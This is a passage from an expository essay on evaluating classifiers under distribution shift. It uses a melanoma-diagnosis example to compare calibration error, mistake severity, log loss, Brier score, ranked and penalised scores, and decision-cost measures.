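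Accuracy fell as the corruption increased, and confidence, the highest probability in the vector, became a worse guide to accuracy. The researchers measured this with the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The table gives this error in percentage points for a single network and for an ensemble, which averages the vectors of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The three columns give the quartiles over all corrupted versions of the test images.

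| Images and classifier | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

When a single network made the predictions, its confidence was off by at least 28.8 percentage points on a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Ensembles did much better but also got worse under strong corruption. Recalibrating a single network on uncorrupted data helped less than using an ensemble.

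The researchers also report log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of p_y, whereas calibration error uses the highest probability. For the single ImageNet network, the median log loss over the corrupted versions was 2.91 and the upper quartile was 4.31, which correspond to a typical p_y (a geometric mean) of about 0.054 and 0.013. In a quarter of the corrupted versions, the true class therefore typically received about 1 percent or less, much as in our melanoma example. An equal division among the 1,000 classes would give each only 0.001, so even these vectors contained some information about the true class.

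Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers on inputs whose true class was not among those they could predict. Most of the methods trained on handwritten digits gave high confidence to images from a completely different collection. In another test, they trained classifiers on the DNA of 10 classes of bacteria and added 60 unknown classes to the test data. Even for the best method, fewer than 65 percent of predictions with at least 90 percent confidence were right. That figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the test contains, but it shows that a high confidence threshold doesn't reliably exclude them.

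These networks are old, and ResNet-50, the one used for ImageNet, is far smaller than today's large models. *TrustLoRA* (2025) found a similar pattern in another small network trained on CIFAR-10. As corruption increased, confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The network also became worse at distinguishing known from unknown classes when the images of known classes were corrupted. A hospital that uses confidence to decide which doubtful cases to refer to a specialist would therefore get the least help from it when the classifier makes the most errors.

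Newer models can also be badly overconfident. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examines the confidence that vision-language models, which take both images and text, state in words. Two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had calibration errors of 43 and 40 percentage points. Training with the *VL-Calibration* (2026) method reduced these to 12 and 8 points. Even so, the stated confidence depended least on the quality of the model's description of the image. If this also holds for unfamiliar images, a model that misreads one may stay just as confident, but the experiment did not test distribution shift.

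*CALIBER* (2026) trained language models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems to give better estimates of their own confidence. The improvement carried over to two collections of quite different questions, but noticeable gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

Classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, but not always. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives results for a vision-language model on ten specialised image collections, without additional training on them. On the hardest collection, the model was right only 35.9 percent of the time, but its calibration error was 6.6 points, so its average confidence was at most about 42 percent.

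Except for *TrustLoRA*, these recent results are only indirect evidence about P, Q and R. A confidence stated in words is a single number, and a calibration error summarises only the highest probability in the vector, so we can't tell from either which wrong classes receive the rest of the probability.

### Which wrong classes receive the probability?

When the most probable class is wrong, the other probabilities may still help identify the true class. By chance alone, if the remaining classes were ranked at random, the true class would come second in one third of errors with four classes, but second to fifth in only 0.4 percent of errors with 1,000 classes. A shortlist of five can therefore be useful for ImageNet even if it often misses the true class, whereas ranking the true class second among four skin conditions means little.

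Good numbers on this are hard to find. Ovadia and colleagues plotted how often the true ImageNet class was missing from the top five at each level of corruption, but they did not include the values in their tables. There is more evidence on whether the wrong class a model chooses is related to the true one.

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, measured the severity of mistakes with a tree of classes, in which dogs and cats share a closer ancestor than dogs and cars. The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest group that contains both the true and the predicted class. When they compared well-known ImageNet networks from different years, they found that newer ones made far fewer mistakes, but the mistakes were about as severe as before. The test images were ordinary ones, without deliberate shift.

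Shi and colleagues used a similar measure under shift. They define the distance between the true and the predicted class as the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes in the smallest group that contains both. A distance of 6 means a group of 64 classes, and the maximum for ImageNet is about 10. The table compares the average distance over mistakes for ResNet50, which was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and a version of CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

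| Test images | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 distance | CLIP accuracy | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 6.54 | 57.9% | 6.33 |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 61.0% | 6.86 | 51.1% | 6.54 |
| Sketches | 23.5% | 7.90 | 33.2% | 6.78 |
| Art and other renditions | 36.1% | 8.78 | 56.2% | 7.76 |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 1.8% | 8.42 | 21.8% | 7.86 |
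| Objects in unusual positions and settings | 31.6% | 8.03 | 39.8% | 7.82 |

Both models made more distant mistakes under shift. On sketches, ResNet50's typical mistake stayed within a group of about 240 classes, compared with about 90 on ordinary photographs. CLIP's group grew only from about 80 classes to 110. The sketches are the fairest comparison because they cover all 1,000 classes, while the last three collections do not. It is uncertain how related the mistakes still are to the true class in the worst cases, since random mistakes would also average somewhat less than 10.

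Across 75 models, the distance of mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicted accuracy on the four most shifted collections much better than accuracy on the ordinary photographs did (correlations of 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.09 to 0.52). But most of this advantage comes from comparing two families of models. Among the 36 models trained only on class labels, accuracy on the ordinary photographs predicted about as well as distance did. The result is consistent with the idea that models with closer mistakes rely on more dependable features, but doesn't prove it.

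A lower average severity can also be misleading. On a dataset with 608 classes, Bertinetto and colleagues used the family tree of classes in training and reduced the average height of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58, but the share of wrong answers rose from 31.6 to 37.2 percent. If right answers count as zero, the average over all images rose from 2.20 to 2.45. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that strong versions of such training lower the average largely by adding many mild mistakes. An evaluation should therefore count the mistakes at each level of severity, as *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) does.

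These measures cover only the class the model chose. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, used whole probability vectors. They applied 12 kinds of distortion at 10 levels to images of handwritten digits, and the average accuracy of a small network fell from 97.6 to 48.8 percent. For the digit 5, the true class had the highest average probability at every level of distortion, so the vectors kept some information about the true class even when the network was often wrong.

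I would not use their matrix to judge how likely each digit is to be mistaken for each other digit, although it is intended to show this. The researchers based the entry for sevens mistaken for twos on the one seven whose vector was closest to a typical vector for a two. A single odd image can therefore determine an entry, regardless of how common such mistakes are. The entry for nines mistaken for sevens was not high, although this was the most common error on the undistorted images. The researchers also propose testing whether the same pairs of digits remain easy to confuse as distortion increases, but give no results.

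Work on human vision suggests that such patterns may not be stable. According to *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people make similar mistakes across different kinds of mild image distortion, but their mistakes vary more across kinds when the distortion is strong. If classifiers behave the same way, a table of common confusions under mild shift would be a poor guide to severe shift.

Distribution shift sometimes clearly pushes errors in one direction. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts peer reviews of scientific papers into machine-written, machine-polished and human-written ones. For reviews from language models and prompts that were not in its training data, the share of machine-written reviews it recognised fell from 91 to 65 percent, and the share of its "human" labels that were correct fell from 75 to 42 percent. The researchers regard the classifier as cautious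 because it rarely labels a human reviewer's work as machine-written. An editor who wants to keep machine-written reviews out would consider missing them the more serious error.

For the same reason, confusing two related classes can still be harmful. Moles and melanomas both arise from pigment cells, while squamous-cell carcinomas and benign keratoses arise from another type of skin cell. In a family tree based on cell type, mole is therefore the closest wrong class to melanoma, and forecast Q's mistake counts as milder than forecast P's. But acting on Q would send a patient with cancer home, and the classifiers that Shakir and colleagues tested often mistook melanomas for moles.

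## What do accuracy, log loss and the Brier score measure when a prediction is badly wrong?

Developers usually summarise a classifier's predictions with accuracy, log loss or the Brier score. None of these distinguishes forecast P, which leads the doctor to biopsy the melanoma, from forecast Q, which leads her to send the patient home.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Least-cost action | Realised cost |
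|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4.605 | 1.921 | Biopsy | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 4.605 | 1.921 | Discharge | 20 |
| R | 0 | 4.605 | 1.307 | Biopsy | 0 |

Accuracy counts all wrong labels the same. It is 0 for P and also for (0.45, 0.46, 0.05, 0.04), where melanoma comes second by one percentage point. Log loss separates these two vectors, at 4.605 for P and 0.80 for the near miss. But it depends only on p_y, which is 0.01 in P, Q and R, so it is the same for all three.

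The Brier score uses every entry of the vector. It squares the gap between each class's probability and its outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares. For P this gives 0.99² + 0.97² + 0.01² + 0.01² = 1.921. Q has the same score because it contains the same four numbers with carcinoma and mole swapped. R has a lower score because three gaps of 0.33 have a smaller sum of squares than one gap of 0.97 and two of 0.01. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) points out that the Brier score favours forecasts that spread the wrong probability evenly.

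Spreading probability more evenly over the wrong classes can improve the Brier score without making the forecast safe. Suppose a fourth forecast for the melanoma is (0.01, 0.01, 0.49, 0.49), in the usual order of melanoma, carcinoma, mole and keratosis. Its Brier score is 1.460, much better than P's 1.921, but it gives the two cancers a combined probability of only 0.02, so the doctor would send the patient home.

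### How much the wrong classes can add

The Brier score has two parts:

(1 − p_y)² + the sum of p_k² over all wrong classes k

With K classes, the second part is smallest, at (1 − p_y)² / (K − 1), when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. It is largest, at (1 − p_y)², when one wrong class has all the remaining probability. The table shows both limits for four classes.

| p_y | First part | Second part, equal shares | Second part, one class |
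|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

When p_y is 0.95, the way the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes can change the Brier score by less than 0.002. When p_y is 0.05, it can change the score by up to 0.60, which is 361 times as much. A good classifier gives most true classes a high probability on familiar data, so its average Brier score there depends almost entirely on p_y. When shift lowers p_y, the division among the wrong classes has a larger effect on the score.

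The same formula shows when a forecast can get a better (lower) Brier score despite a lower p_y. With four classes, only a forecast with a p_y above about 0.88 can score better than one with a p_y of 0.90. But if p_y is 0.05 and one wrong class has all the remaining probability, the forecast scores 1.805. That is worse than the 1.333 for a forecast that gives the true class zero probability and divides the probability equally among the other three.

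A change in the predicted probabilities can have little effect on the score and still change the decision. In the earlier example, where the true class, harmless mole, has a probability of 0.90, the Brier score is 0.02 whether the other 0.10 is on keratosis or melanoma, but putting it on melanoma leads to a needless biopsy.

### Why two proper scores can disagree

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper and widely used. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic score. Yet the two scores can rank the same two forecasts in opposite order. Suppose there are three classes, with the true class first.

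| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.49, 0.49) | 1.441 | 3.912 |
| (0.05, 0.95, 0) | 1.805 | 2.996 |

The first forecast has the better Brier score and the second has the better log loss. Both scores are proper, but this only guarantees that the true probabilities have the best expected score. It doesn't determine how a score ranks two wrong forecasts.

The disagreement can also persist over any number of cases. Let q_k be the true probability of class k and p_k the forecast. The expected score then exceeds the best possible one by

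- q_1 ln(q_1 / p_1) + … + q_K ln(q_K / p_K) for log loss
- (p_1 − q_1)² + … + (p_K − q_K)² for the Brier score

Both quantities are zero only if the forecast equals the true probabilities, but otherwise they measure the distance from the truth differently. Suppose that 10 percent of patients with certain symptoms have disease A, 80 percent have disease B and 10 percent have disease C. One program always reports (0.001, 0.800, 0.199) and another always reports (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The first program has the smaller excess on the Brier score, 0.02 against 0.06, because none of its probabilities is off by more than 0.1. The second has the smaller excess on log loss, 0.09 against 0.39, because the first program almost rules out disease A, which one patient in ten has.

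Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, compares two forecasts of a quantity that follows a bell curve. Both have the right centre, but one is too wide by some factor and the other is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast scores better under log loss and a version of the Brier score. The narrow one scores better under the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative probabilities. The two score equally under a fourth proper score, the spherical score. Du stresses that the example doesn't show a general preference for wide or narrow forecasts.

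Given enough data, a classifier that outputs the true probabilities will do best on every strictly proper score (one that only the true probabilities optimise). Under severe shift, usually no candidate outputs the true probabilities, so the choice between two classifiers may depend on which score is used.

### Should the wrong classes count?

Statisticians call a score local if it depends only on the probability of what actually happened. Log loss is local, and the Brier score with three or more classes isn't. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) credits Bernardo (1979) with the central theorem: with more than two classes, every local proper score has the form

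−a ln p_y + b_y

where a is a positive constant and b_y depends only on which class is true. The term b_y is the same for every forecast of a given case, so for comparing forecasts log loss is the only local proper score, up to scaling.

To prove this for smooth scores, suppose a forecaster receives the score f_k(p_k) when class k is true. The expected score is q_1 f_1(p_1) + … + q_K f_K(p_K), where q_k is the true probability of class k. Propriety requires that this be lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. At that point, moving a tiny amount of probability from one class to another must leave the expected score unchanged, to a first approximation, so q_k f_k′(q_k) must have the same value for every class, where f_k′ is the slope of f_k. With three or more classes, q_1 can vary while q_2 stays fixed, because the third class can absorb the difference. The value for class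 2 then stays constant, so the value for class 1 must too. If that constant is −a, the slope is −a/q, and the score is −a ln q plus a constant.

With two classes, fixing one probability fixes the other, so the argument fails. For example, the two-class Brier score is 2(1 − p_y)², which is local and proper. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) notes that weaker definitions of locality allow other scores even with more than two classes.

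MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, argues that the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen should not affect the score. In his imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana, one forecaster gives a probability of 0.50 to a Brazil win, 0.30 to a draw and 0.20 to a Brazil loss. Another gives 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gave the actual result more probability but has the worse Brier score, 0.405 against 0.380. MacKay considers this unfair. The second forecaster has the better log loss, 0.598 against 0.693.

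Log loss is also easier to interpret. Du points out that a difference of one bit, or 0.693 with natural logarithms, means that one forecaster typically gave the actual outcome twice as much probability as the other. Log loss doesn't depend on how finely developers divide the wrong classes. If developers replace "mole" with "flat mole" and "raised mole", and forecast Q gives each of them 0.485, Q's Brier score falls from 1.921 to 1.451, although the classifier knows nothing new about the melanoma and the doctor does the same as before. Its log loss stays at 4.605. Du describes a related problem with the continuous ranked probability score. Converting forecasts of wind speed into forecasts of wind power, which grows with the cube of the speed, reversed the ranking of two forecasts for some wind speeds, even though the conversion added no information.

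People who act on the whole vector of predicted probabilities have a good reply. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, recounts an argument by Constantinou and Fenton about a gambler who wants to bet that the away team will not win, in a match that ends in a home win.

| Forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win | Probability that the bet succeeds | Log loss | Brier score |
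|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.562 | 0.304 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.511 | 0.240 |

The first forecast gives the successful bet a higher probability, but the second is better on both scores. The doctor is in a similar position to the gambler, because her decision depends on the combined probability of the two cancers.

Wheatcroft objects that one match can't show which forecast was better. Suppose a forecaster is certain of a home win, but the true probabilities are 0.9 for a home win and 0.1 for a draw. If the home team wins, the forecast looks perfect, but over a series of such matches there will eventually be a draw, which the forecaster gave zero probability. By the same reasoning, one melanoma can't show that P is a better forecast than Q. A defender of log loss could add that it eventually tests every entry of the vector, since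 it scores the probability of carcinoma whenever the lesion is a carcinoma.

A score can test every entry without weighting the entries by the harm they can do. Suppose that 50 of 100 lesions at the new hospital are melanomas and 50 are moles. One classifier returns P for every lesion, and another returns Q.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average log loss | Average Brier score | Total realised cost |
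|---|---|---|---|---|
| P for every lesion | 0% | 4.605 | 1.921 | 50 |
| Q for every lesion | 50% | 2.318 | 0.961 | 1,000 |

The second classifier does better on all three scores, and it does describe these lesions better, because half of them are moles. But using it would mean sending home 50 patients with melanoma, while using the first would mean 50 needless biopsies. The scores cannot reflect this difference because they do not include how harmful each kind of error is.

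The gambler and the doctor therefore have a good argument against relying on log loss alone, but a weak one for using the Brier score instead. The Brier score measures how concentrated the probability is, but they need to know how much of it the classifier gives to particular groups of classes.

### Ordered and related classes

If the classes have a natural order, a score can take account of how far the wrong probability lies from the true class. The best-known example is the ranked probability score:

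(F_1 − O_1)² + … + (F_{K−1} − O_{K−1})²

F_j is the combined probability of the first j classes in the order, and O_j is 1 if the true class is one of them and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score is proper. In another of Constantinou and Fenton's matches, two forecasts both give the actual home win 0.60. The first gives the draw 0.25 and the away win 0.15, and the second gives the draw 0.15 and the away win 0.25. Log loss and the Brier score are the same for both forecasts, as they are for P and Q. The ranked probability score is 0.18 for the first and 0.22 for the second, because a draw is closer to a home win in the order than an away win is.

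Skin diseases have no such natural order, so developers would have to choose one. They might order the classes by danger or group them by cell type, which would put moles next to melanomas.

| Order of classes | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, carcinoma, mole, keratosis | 0.98 | 1.94 | 1.52 |
| Melanoma, carcinoma, keratosis, mole | 0.98 | 2.88 | 1.52 |
| Melanoma, mole, keratosis, carcinoma | 2.88 | 0.98 | 1.52 |

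The first two orders put P ahead of Q, as the doctor would want. They differ only in that the two harmless classes swap places, which doesn't matter for her decision but raises Q's score by almost half. In the third order, Q has the best score of the three. The ranked probability score separates P from Q only because someone has decided beforehand which mistakes are close.

Even when classes have a natural order, the ranked probability score doesn't always reward probability near the true class. Du shows this for forecasts with two peaks, and the same can happen with classes. Suppose a disease has five stages and the patient is at stage 3. One forecast gives stages 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each. Another gives stage 1 a probability of 0.8 and stage 3 a probability of 0.2. Only the second forecast gives the true stage any probability, and both place the rest two stages away. Yet the second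 has the worse score, 1.28 against 1.00, because the first forecast's errors on either side of stage 3 partly balance in the cumulative probabilities.

Wheatcroft also tested the scores in simulated football seasons and with probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds. Log loss identified perfect forecasts with fewer matches than the Brier score or the ranked probability score. This supports using log loss when one of the forecasts is perfect, but it is weaker evidence for using it to choose between two classifiers that are both badly wrong.

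Hilfiker and colleagues generalise the idea from ordered classes to classes connected in any network. Their "resistance score" uses the distances between classes in the network and remains strictly proper. It reduces to the Brier score if every pair of classes is directly connected, and to the ranked probability score if the classes form a line. The network can also be a tree, such as one that first separates cancers from harmless lesions and then divides each group into its two diagnoses. If all branches are equally long, the score for this tree is, apart from scaling, the Brier score for the four diagnoses plus a second Brier score for whether the lesion is cancer.

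| Forecast | Four diagnoses | Cancer or harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.921 | 0.001 | 1.922 |
| R | 1.307 | 0.871 | 2.178 |
| Q | 1.921 | 1.921 | 3.842 |

This ranking suits the doctor much better than the ordinary Brier score's, but it depends on the tree. A tree based on cell type would give Q a total of 1.922 and P 3.842. Developers who want the score to reflect harm therefore need to base the tree on what the doctor will do, even if biologists classify the diseases differently.

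### A single near-zero probability

Log loss has no upper limit. It grows by about 2.3 every time p_y falls to a tenth of its value, and becomes infinite when p_y is zero. MacKay thinks this is sometimes appropriate, since a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt. He also mentions "Cromwell's rule", under which forecasters should never give anything a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

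Classifiers sometimes output exact zeros, for instance when a computer rounds extremely small numbers. Evaluation software therefore often clips the probabilities, replacing anything below a tiny limit with that limit. The choice of limit can decide which classifier looks better. Suppose one classifier gives the true class 0.90 in 990 of 1,000 cases and exactly 0 in the other ten, while another gives it 0.70 every time. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, the first classifier has the better average log loss, about 0.27 compared with 0.36. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, the first classifier's loss rises to about 0.45, so the second looks better.

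| Clipping limit | Average log loss, ten zeros | Average log loss, always 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 (10⁻⁷) | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.000000000000001 (10⁻¹⁵) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| None | Infinite | 0.36 |

The classifier with the zeros has the lower average log loss under the first limit and the higher one under the second. If the true class has a probability of 0.90 in 999 cases, a single additional case with a zero clipped to 10⁻¹⁵ raises the average log loss from 0.105 to 0.140. The Brier score is at most 2 per case, so ten cases out of 1,000 can add at most 0.02 to the average. Here the classifier with the zeros has the lower Brier score, however the two classifiers divide probability among the wrong classes.

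Clipping also makes log loss slightly improper. Forecasters who believe a class has a probability of 10⁻⁸ can report zero, be scored as if they had reported the clipping limit of 10⁻⁷, and move the 10⁻⁸ to another class. This hardly matters in practice, but anyone who publishes an average log loss should state the clipping limit and the number of cases it affected.

The patients with basal-cell carcinoma at the second hospital, for whom p_y is always zero, are a more serious problem. Just one of them makes the average log loss infinite without clipping. Clipping keeps it finite, but each of these patients then adds the same large number, whether the classifier gave most of its probability to the other cancers or to moles, so their total contribution depends only on how many there are. Their Brier scores range from 1.25 to 2 depending on how concentrated the probability is, which again doesn't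 show whether the doctor will take a biopsy.

### Penalties for wrong labels

Another criticism of log loss and the Brier score is that they can score a wrong label better than a right one. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) gives an example with three classes, the second of which is the true class.

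| Forecast | Label | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | Right | 0.653 | 1.079 |
| (0.51, 0.49, 0) | Wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 |

The forecast with the wrong label does better on both scores because it gives the true class much more probability. The researchers want every forecast with a right label to score better than every forecast with a wrong one, and they call a score with this property "superior". They therefore add a fixed penalty whenever the label is wrong. With c classes, the penalty is (c − 1)/c for the Brier score and ln c for log loss.

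Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, shows that smaller penalties are enough. The worst possible right answer is one where the true class barely wins with a probability just above 1/c and the other classes share the rest, which gives a Brier score of about (c − 1)/c. The best possible wrong answer is one where the true class narrowly loses to a single competitor at almost 0.5 each, which gives a Brier score of about 0.5. The penalty only has to close the gap between these two numbers, so any penalty above

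(c − 1)/c − 1/2 = (c − 2)/(2c)

is sufficient. For log loss the corresponding gap is ln c − ln 2. The original penalties were larger because they assumed, in effect, that a wrong answer could have a perfect score of 0.

| Classes | Original Brier penalty | Smallest sufficient penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 2.11 |

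With two classes, the gap is zero, because the true class wins exactly when it has more than half the probability.

The penalised scores remain proper because a forecaster who reports the true probabilities also names the most likely class, which minimises the expected number of wrong labels. The only complication is that if the scorer counts a tied class as correct, a forecaster can always avoid the penalty by giving every class the same probability. Ahmadian therefore recommends a fixed rule that selects one class from any tie.

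The size of the penalty matters because a large one outweighs differences in the predicted probabilities. Ahmadian found this problem in the software for the original proposal, which divided the Brier score, but not the penalty, by the number of classes, c. This made the penalty c times as large relative to the score. With 13 classes, it was equivalent to adding a penalty of 12 to an ordinary Brier score, which is at most 2, so the program ranked classifiers essentially by their number of errors. All the experiments in the original paper used this version.

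Ahmadian's own experiment tested whether penalised scores help developers decide which version of a network to keep. The networks learned to classify handwritten digits or the CIFAR-10 images, with the full training data, less data, some wrong labels, or both less data and wrong labels. The four conditions that were hard enough to be informative gave these averages for the Brier score:

| Penalty | Macro-F1 | Calibration error, percentage points |
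|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 19.4 |
| Just above the smallest sufficient one | 0.640 | 20.8 |
| Original | 0.648 | 22.5 |
| Very large | 0.653 | 24.8 |

Larger penalties selected networks with a higher macro-F1, which weights every class equally, but with less reliable probabilities. The gain in macro-F1 was small, with the original penalty averaging 0.0036 higher than the smaller one over all eight combinations of dataset and condition (95 percent interval −0.0020 to 0.0092). A further test with 47 classes showed no gain.

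The experiment also couldn't show why a gain might occur. For comparison, Ahmadian had planned to use a mixture of the Brier score and the error rate that was supposed to lack the "superior" property. But the mixture turned out to be the penalised score in another form, and it had the property at every tested weight except zero. Selecting networks directly by their error rate worked about as well as using the largest penalties.

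A more basic objection to ranking all right labels above all wrong ones is that a forecast with the wrong label can lead to the better decision. For the harmless mole, the forecast with 0.90 on mole and 0.10 on melanoma has the right label but leads to a needless biopsy. If the forecast instead puts 0.97 on keratosis and 0.01 on each of the other three classes, its label is wrong, but the doctor correctly sends the patient home. A "superior" score must still favour the first forecast because its label is right.

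The penalties don't help in the melanoma case either, because P, Q and R all have the wrong label and so receive the same penalty. The smallest sufficient penalty for four classes raises the Brier scores of P and Q to just over 2.171 and that of R to just over 1.557. Ahmadian suggests replacing the single penalty with a full cost matrix, which could treat P and Q differently. Ahmadian expects the resulting score to remain proper but has not yet proved it.

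## How can the costs of decisions be built into a score?

A hospital that knows what its mistakes cost can measure a classifier by those costs. For each test case, an evaluator finds the least-cost action according to the probability vector, looks up what that action costs given the true class, and averages the results. For n cases, the average realised cost is

(C(y_1, a_1) + … + C(y_n, a_n)) / n

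where y_i is the true class of case i and a_i is the least-cost action. The evaluator needs the true classes because the classifier's own expected costs can be far too low, as they are under forecast Q.

### Two classifiers and 1,000 melanomas

Suppose the second hospital tests two classifiers, A and B, on 1,000 images of melanomas. When either classifier is right, it gives melanoma a probability of 0.90 and splits the remaining 0.10 equally among the three wrong classes. A is right on 800 images. For the other 200, it returns forecast P, which puts nearly all the probability on carcinoma. B is right on 850 images. For the other 150, it returns forecast Q, which puts nearly all the probability on mole.

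| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Average log loss | 1.005 | 0.780 |
| Average Brier score | 0.395 | 0.300 |
| Average realised cost | 0 | 3.0 |

B does better on the first three measures because it fails less often and those measures treat the two kinds of failure alike. But A's failures still lead to biopsies, while B's send 150 patients with melanoma home, at a cost of 20 each.

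This test is too easy for A, since a program that recommended a biopsy for everybody would also have a cost of zero. The hospital has to include benign lesions. Let m be the share of melanomas among all cases, and let x be the extra share of benign lesions that the doctor would biopsy if she used A instead of B. Per case, B's missed melanomas cost 3m and A's extra biopsies cost x(1 − m), so A is cheaper as long as

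x < 3m / (1 − m)

If melanomas make up 10 percent of the cases, A has the lower cost as long as its extra needless biopsies affect less than a third of the benign lesions. If melanomas make up only 1 percent, that limit falls to 3 percent. If they make up more than 25 percent, A has the lower cost however many needless biopsies it causes. A change in the class shares can therefore reverse the ranking even if neither classifier gets better or worse at recognising any disease.

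Suppose melanomas make up 10 percent of the cases, and the doctor would biopsy 30 percent of the benign lesions when using A and 10 percent when using B. The average cost is 0.27 for A and 0.39 for B. Biopsying everyone would cost 0.90, and sending everyone home would cost 2.00, so using either classifier is much better than using neither.

Unlike log loss, realised cost stays finite without clipping when a disease was missing from the training data, provided the cost matrix has a row for it. But a few high-cost errors can dominate the average. With 1,000 melanomas, B's average cost of 3.0 has a standard error of about 0.2. With 52, the number in the Brazilian photographs that Shakir and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 1.0.

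Average realised cost is a proper score. Reporting the true probabilities leads to the action with the lowest expected cost, so no other report can do better on average. But many other reports do equally well, because the cost changes only when the action does. If one classifier gives the two cancers a combined probability of 0.05 and another gives them 0.98, the doctor takes a biopsy either way. Both classifiers then have the same realised cost, even though the first would fail if her threshold were slightly higher.

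### Averaging over many possible costs

Developers often don't know the costs, especially if many hospitals will use the classifier, but they can average the cost over many possible decisions. Suppose there are only two outcomes, cancer and harmless, and the costs are scaled so that a needless biopsy costs c and a missed cancer costs 1 − c. The doctor then takes a biopsy when the probability of cancer, f, is above c. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, c is 1/21, and if they are equally bad, c is 1/2.

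For a patient with cancer, the forecast f leads to a missed cancer at every threshold above f. If every threshold gets the same weight, 2, the total cost is

∫ 2(1 − c) dc, from c = f to c = 1, which equals (1 − f)²

For a harmless lesion, the same calculation gives f². These are the squared errors that make up the Brier score. (The two-class Brier score defined earlier is twice as large because it counts the error for both classes.) If each threshold instead gets the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the total for a patient with cancer is the integral of 1/c from f to 1, which is −ln f, the log loss. Putting all the weight on c = 1/2 gives the share of wrong labels.

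| Score | Weight on threshold c | Weight at 1/21 compared with 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The same everywhere | 1 |
| Log loss | 1 / (c(1 − c)) | 5.5 |
| Accuracy | All at 1/2 | 0 |

Statisticians have known these formulas for decades. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) use them to criticise all three scores for making assumptions they call "pathological". Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. The Brier score treats every cost ratio as equally plausible, although missing a disease is usually much worse than treating someone needlessly. Log loss gives unlimited weight to extreme thresholds, where one kind of error does almost no harm and the doctor hardly needs a forecast.

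Log loss may suit decisions in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, noting that log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio. For example, the range in which a missed cancer is 1 to 10 times as bad as a needless biopsy gets the same total weight as the range in which it is 10 to 100 times as bad. For a doctor with a ratio of 20, log loss emphasizes the relevant thresholds more than the Brier score does, but it also gives weight to ratios of a million to one.

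Researchers rarely use the Brier score or log loss to evaluate classifiers. Flores, Schiff and their co-authors used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024: ICML, which covers all of machine learning, FAccT, which is about fairness and accountability, and CHIL, which is about health. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, with a share of over 50 percent. The Brier score stayed below 15 percent and log loss below 5 percent. The exact shares depend on how well the language model sorted the papers, but the gap is large.

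The most popular metric at the health conference was the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the patients. If distribution shift divided every predicted probability of cancer by ten, the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities for many patients with cancer would fall below the doctor's threshold.

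### When does a score rank classifiers as their costs would?

Schneider and colleagues give a precise condition for a score to match a family of decisions, such as biopsy decisions with different thresholds. Let M be the score and U_c the benefit of the decisions at threshold c, so that −U_c is their cost. M is "decision-aligned" if there are fixed weights π(c) such that, for any set of true labels, some strictly increasing function h satisfies

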